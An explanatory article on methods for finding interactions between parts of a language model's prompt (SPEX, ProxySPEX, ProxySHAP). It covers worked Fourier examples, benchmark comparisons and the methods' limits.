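Even exact Shapley values give each part of an input a single score, but a language model's answer may depend on facts that help only in combination. Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 sentences from different articles and a question about where a film's director was born. One sentence names the director, another gives that person's birthplace hundreds of sentences later, and a correct answer requires both. As with Delaunay's code words, single scores can't show whether both sentences are necessary or either one is enough.

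Single scores are also poor predictors of what the model does when parts of the prompt are missing. If each sentence has a 50% chance of being removed, the best formula with one score per sentence has an R-squared of 0.67 when the answer needs two sentences, 0.43 when it needs three and 0.27 when it needs four.

Testing every combination is impractical. A thousand sentences form 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. An ordinary regression that scores every sentence and every pair has 500,501 unknowns, including the constant, and needs at least that many model runs. At ten runs per second, those runs take about 14 hours. Scoring the triples as well would take more than six months.

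### A double negative as four terms

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the combinations by applying a Fourier transform to subsets of the prompt. Instead of the waves used for a sound recording, this transform adds up patterns that switch between +1 and −1 as parts of the prompt are removed or restored.

Let $S$ be the set of parts that stay in the prompt and $f(S)$ the model's output. Each set of parts $T$ has a term $F(T)$. The term counts positively if an even number of its parts stay in the prompt, and negatively if an odd number do:

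$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, f(S)$$

Take the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose only "never" and "fails" can be removed, and a sentiment model gives these outputs:

| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Only "never" | −3 |
| Only "fails" | −3 |
| Both | 5 |

Four outputs give four terms:

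| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | (1 − 3 − 3 + 5) / 4 | 0 |
| "never" | (1 + 3 − 3 − 5) / 4 | −1 |
| "fails" | (1 − 3 + 3 − 5) / 4 | −1 |
| "never" and "fails" | (1 + 3 + 3 + 5) / 4 | 3 |

For the full sentence, both single-word terms change sign and the pair's term doesn't, so the output is 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

The squares of all the terms except the constant add up to the variance of the output over the four versions. Here the squares are 1, 1 and 9, so the pair accounts for 9/11 of the variance, or 82%. A formula with one score per word can explain at most the other 18%.

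The Shapley values are +2 for each word, although either word alone makes the sentence negative. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, where methods that score single words gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails". The conversion from terms to Shapley values shows why:

$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\; |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

Only terms with an odd number of parts affect the Shapley values, so the pair's term has no effect on either word's value, even though it is the largest of the four.

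### Finding the large terms with 43,008 runs

With 1,000 parts there are $2^{1000}$ terms, far too many to calculate. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and that each of these involves few parts. It chooses its altered prompts, or masks, so that it can tell the large terms apart.

1. Connect each part at random to some of eight switches. A part stays in the prompt if an odd number of its switches are on. Eight switches have 256 settings, so this gives 256 masks.
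2. Run the model on all 256 and apply the Fourier transform to the outputs. The result is 256 sums, called bins. Every one of the original terms falls into exactly one bin, and each bin holds the total of its terms.
3. Choose a group of parts and flip them in every mask, removing those that were present and restoring those that were absent. Run the model again. A term changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its parts.
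4. Repeat this with 55 different groups. If a bin contains only one large term, the sign changes reveal which parts belong to it.
5. Do all of this for three random sets of connections. Once SPEX has identified a term, it subtracts it from the bins it fell into under the other connections. This may leave another large term alone in its bin, so SPEX repeats the search until it finds no more.

The total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, counting the unflipped masks, or about 72 minutes at ten runs per second.

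In the double-negative example, a bin with only the pair's term would hold 3. Flipping "never" or "fails" alone would change it to −3, while flipping "acting" would leave it at 3. Testing 1,000 parts one at a time would take 1,000 flips. SPEX needs only 55 because it flips parts in groups taken from an error-correcting code, a method engineers developed to recover messages sent over noisy channels. Here the message is the set of parts in the term, and the noise comes from the many small terms in the same bin.

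The basic decoder always works if the number of parts in the term plus the number of wrong sign readings is at most five. It is sure to identify a pair despite three wrong readings, but a five-part term only if every reading is right. SPEX also uses a decoder that tolerates more errors by taking into account how clear each reading was.

The identified terms form a surrogate that predicts the output for any mask. An analyst can also convert them into Shapley values or other scores.

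### Movie reviews, linked articles and a runaway trolley

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews and two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. Questions in DROP require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, while those in HotpotQA require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The units were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. The model was DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, for the reviews, and a version of Llama with three billion parameters for the other two datasets. The researchers replaced removed units with a symbol for unknown words.

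They compared SPEX with LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values, which are like Shapley values but give every set of units the same weight. They also compared it with three methods that list every interaction up to a chosen size. The table shows R-squared on 10,000 new random masks per input.

| Dataset | Units per input | SPEX | Best method with single scores | Faith-Banzhaf, listing all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
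| Movie reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Movie reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | Too many pairs |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | Too many pairs |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | Too many pairs |

Kang and colleagues put the gain for long inputs at up to 20%. This matches the longest reviews, where 0.71 is 20% higher than 0.59. The gain varies a lot between datasets and lengths.

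The SPEX paper also reports that SPEX can handle about 1,000 units, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. Its results suggest a smaller gap for pairs, since Faith-Banzhaf could list pairwise interactions for inputs of up to 63 units, but four-part interactions only for inputs of up to 15.

In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, human annotators marked three sentences as necessary for the answer. SPEX ranked those three as the most important three-part interaction. Across the dataset, it recovered more of the annotated sentences than the methods that list every interaction.

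R-squared is a limited test because the masks remove about half of the units. A review with half its words missing is hardly readable, and the interactions that matter in it may differ from those that matter in the original.

A modified trolley problem provides a more natural test. In the original, pulling a lever saves five people but kills one. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain your muscles. The model has to say whether "You should not pull the lever" is true. It clearly is, but GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

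In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) replaced these words with synonyms. Changing "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. The altered puzzle is still ordinary English, so this is better evidence than a high R-squared. The paper doesn't report replacing only three of the words, or four others, so the test doesn't show that the effect needs exactly these four.

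### Interactions that build on smaller ones

SPEX sets all its masks in advance and needs tens of thousands of runs, which take a lot of compute for a large model. ProxySPEX, from Butler and colleagues, needs fewer runs because it assumes that large interactions usually build on smaller ones.

This is expected when an answer needs several facts. If a model answers only when sentences A, B and C are all present, the Fourier transform produces equally large terms for A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. A method that has found A can then search for interactions that include A, such as AB, and then for larger ones that include AB.

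Butler and colleagues tested whether real interactions follow this pattern. They listed the largest terms that SPEX found, removed one part at a time from each, and checked how many of the resulting smaller terms were also on the list. If ABC, AB and AC were on it but BC wasn't, ABC would score 2/3. The average score was above 80% for both movie reviews and captioned photographs.

ProxySPEX works in four steps:

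1. Run the model on random masks.
2. Train boosted decision trees to predict the outputs from which parts were present.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier terms exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests.
4. Refit the kept terms to the model's outputs if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

Trees suit this pattern because they split on one part at a time. A tree that checks for "never" and then for "fails" has four leaves, with the values 1, −3, −3 and 5, so it contains the same four terms as before. The training algorithm can select "never" for the first split because the average output is 1 with the word and −1 without it.

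On the movie reviews and the captioned photographs, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R-squared with about a tenth of the model runs. Total time fell by less because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on the reviews and five times as fast on the photographs, where the model took longer to run.

Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX with the LASSO, which gives each part a single score. ProxySPEX had a 15% to 25% higher R-squared, averaged over the datasets, depending on the number of runs. Removing the parts ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those the LASSO selected. As the number of runs grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the LASSO had stopped, as one would expect if the remaining variation came from interactions.

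These tests used texts of 256 to 512 words or 64 to 128 sentences, so they don't cover SPEX's full range. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for the Llama models used on the two question-answering datasets, with eight billion parameters in the main text and three billion in the appendix.

ProxySPEX can fail when large interactions occur without smaller ones among the same parts. If the outputs for the double negative were 3, −3, −3 and 3, only the pair would have a non-zero term. The average output would be 0 with or without "never", so splitting on that word alone would not reduce a tree's error. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with artificial functions made of ten random five-part interactions, on which the trees did poorly. SPEX doesn't need smaller terms to find larger ones.

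### A faster successor, tested on short reviews

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sources of error in ProxySPEX. The method describes the trees, which may differ from the model, and it discards many small Fourier terms, which can add up. A tree of depth $D$ can have up to $4^D$ terms, so keeping them all often takes too much computation. On one dataset with 85 columns, keeping enough terms to make up 99.9% of the total squared size still left out more than 48% of the terms.

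Their method, ProxySHAP, also trains trees on the model's outputs, but calculates the interactions directly from the leaves. Except in a few cases with very shallow trees, this was from 2 to more than 10,000 times as fast as calculating them through the Fourier terms. ProxySHAP can also correct for the trees' errors, as RegressionMSR does for single scores.

The correction adds noise, which grows quickly with the number of units, $d$. Thies and colleagues recommend it for inputs with fewer than 30 units, or when the number of runs is much larger than $d^{k-1}$ for interactions of up to $k$ units. By the second criterion, a prompt with 1,000 sentences calls for many more than 1,000 runs for pairs and many more than a million for triples, so for triples in a long prompt an analyst would normally have to rely on the trees alone.

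Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the older methods. But the three datasets with more than 1,000 units were all tables, and the models being explained were boosted trees, which other trees can easily approximate. The only text dataset contained movie reviews with 14 units each. Thies and colleagues also used standard tree settings for ProxySPEX instead of tuning them as its inventors do. ProxySHAP is therefore promising for long prompts but largely untested on them. The longest texts in these comparisons are still the reviews of up to 2,047 words used to test SPEX.

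### When many combinations matter

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the output depends on more than a small number of terms. This can happen because too many large terms share bins. If 100 large terms fall at random into 256 bins, about 97% of them will be alone in a bin in at least one of the three sets of connections. With 1,000 large terms, only about 6% will be, and subtracting those will leave few of the others alone in a bin. Adding a switch doubles the number of bins, but also the number of runs.

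Some independent evidence suggests that few terms matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that most interactions in language models were close to zero. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) used SPEX on models that generate proteins and accurately predicted the proteins' scores from relatively few terms, most of them involving few parts. But that search excluded interactions of more than five parts.

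A short list of terms from SPEX is weaker evidence, because the method can return only the terms it decodes. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, it found 370 terms on average, with an R-squared of 1.00. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, it found 82, with an R-squared of 0.71. The missing interactions were probably too small to decode or shared their bins with too many others, since longer reviews are unlikely to contain fewer interactions.

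In some tasks, the answer depends on many combinations of parts. Suppose a prompt contains 999 customer comments, almost evenly divided, and asks whether most of them are positive. By a standard result about majority votes, one score per comment explains about 64% of the variation in the answer. The rest comes from a vast number of combinations of comments, each with an effect too small to detect, so SPEX would add little to the single scores.

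Long chains of facts cause a different problem. *GSM* (2026) reports a language model that correctly answered 86% of questions requiring eight linked steps, in prompts of nearly a million tokens. If an answer needs eight facts, random masks that remove half the prompt keep all eight in one run out of 256. The model would fail on almost every mask, so most runs would provide little information. The chain would also produce 255 equally large terms, of which 37 have more than five parts.

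### Combinations hidden inside a unit

If a million tokens were divided into 1,000 units, each unit would be a passage of about 1,000 tokens. The explanation would then miss any interaction within a passage, because each mask would keep or hide the whole passage.

The same happens to the double negative if the whole sentence is one unit. Only two outputs remain, 1 without the sentence and 5 with it. The sentence gets a term of −2 and the constant becomes 3. The pair's term, which was also 3, is now part of the constant, so no score shows it. The explanation correctly shows that the sentence raises the output by 4, but it doesn't show that two negative words produced a positive meaning.

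Using smaller units can also hide an interaction by splitting it among too many parts. For example, if an answer depends on two facts in different sentences, and the model needs three particular words from each, an interaction between two sentences becomes an interaction among six words.

| Unit | "never fails" | The two facts |
|---|---|---|
| Word | A pair | A six-part interaction with 63 equally large terms |
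| Sentence | Invisible | A pair with three equally large terms |
| Passage containing both sentences | Invisible | Invisible |

The complete interaction involves more than the five parts that SPEX allows for if the units are words, but only two if they are sentences, which makes it much easier to find. Sentences suit HotpotQA questions because these typically depend on whole facts, while words are better for negation in a review.

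Treating whole sentences as units can hide which details interact, as a medical example from Butler and colleagues shows. A model diagnoses chronic myeloid leukaemia from a patient's record, and the explanation lists two interactions, one between "10-kg weight loss" and "cellular hyperplasia" and another between "52-year-old" and "immature granulocytic cells". The age and the weight loss are in the same sentence, and so are the two biopsy findings. If sentences were the units, the explanation would show only one interaction between the two sentences, and a doctor couldn't tell which detail the model had combined with which finding.

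MExGen divides only the highest-scoring sentences. A similar method could divide only the sentences that appear in large interactions, which would separate the two combinations in the medical record. It would still miss a double negative within a sentence that scored low and did not interact with any other sentence.
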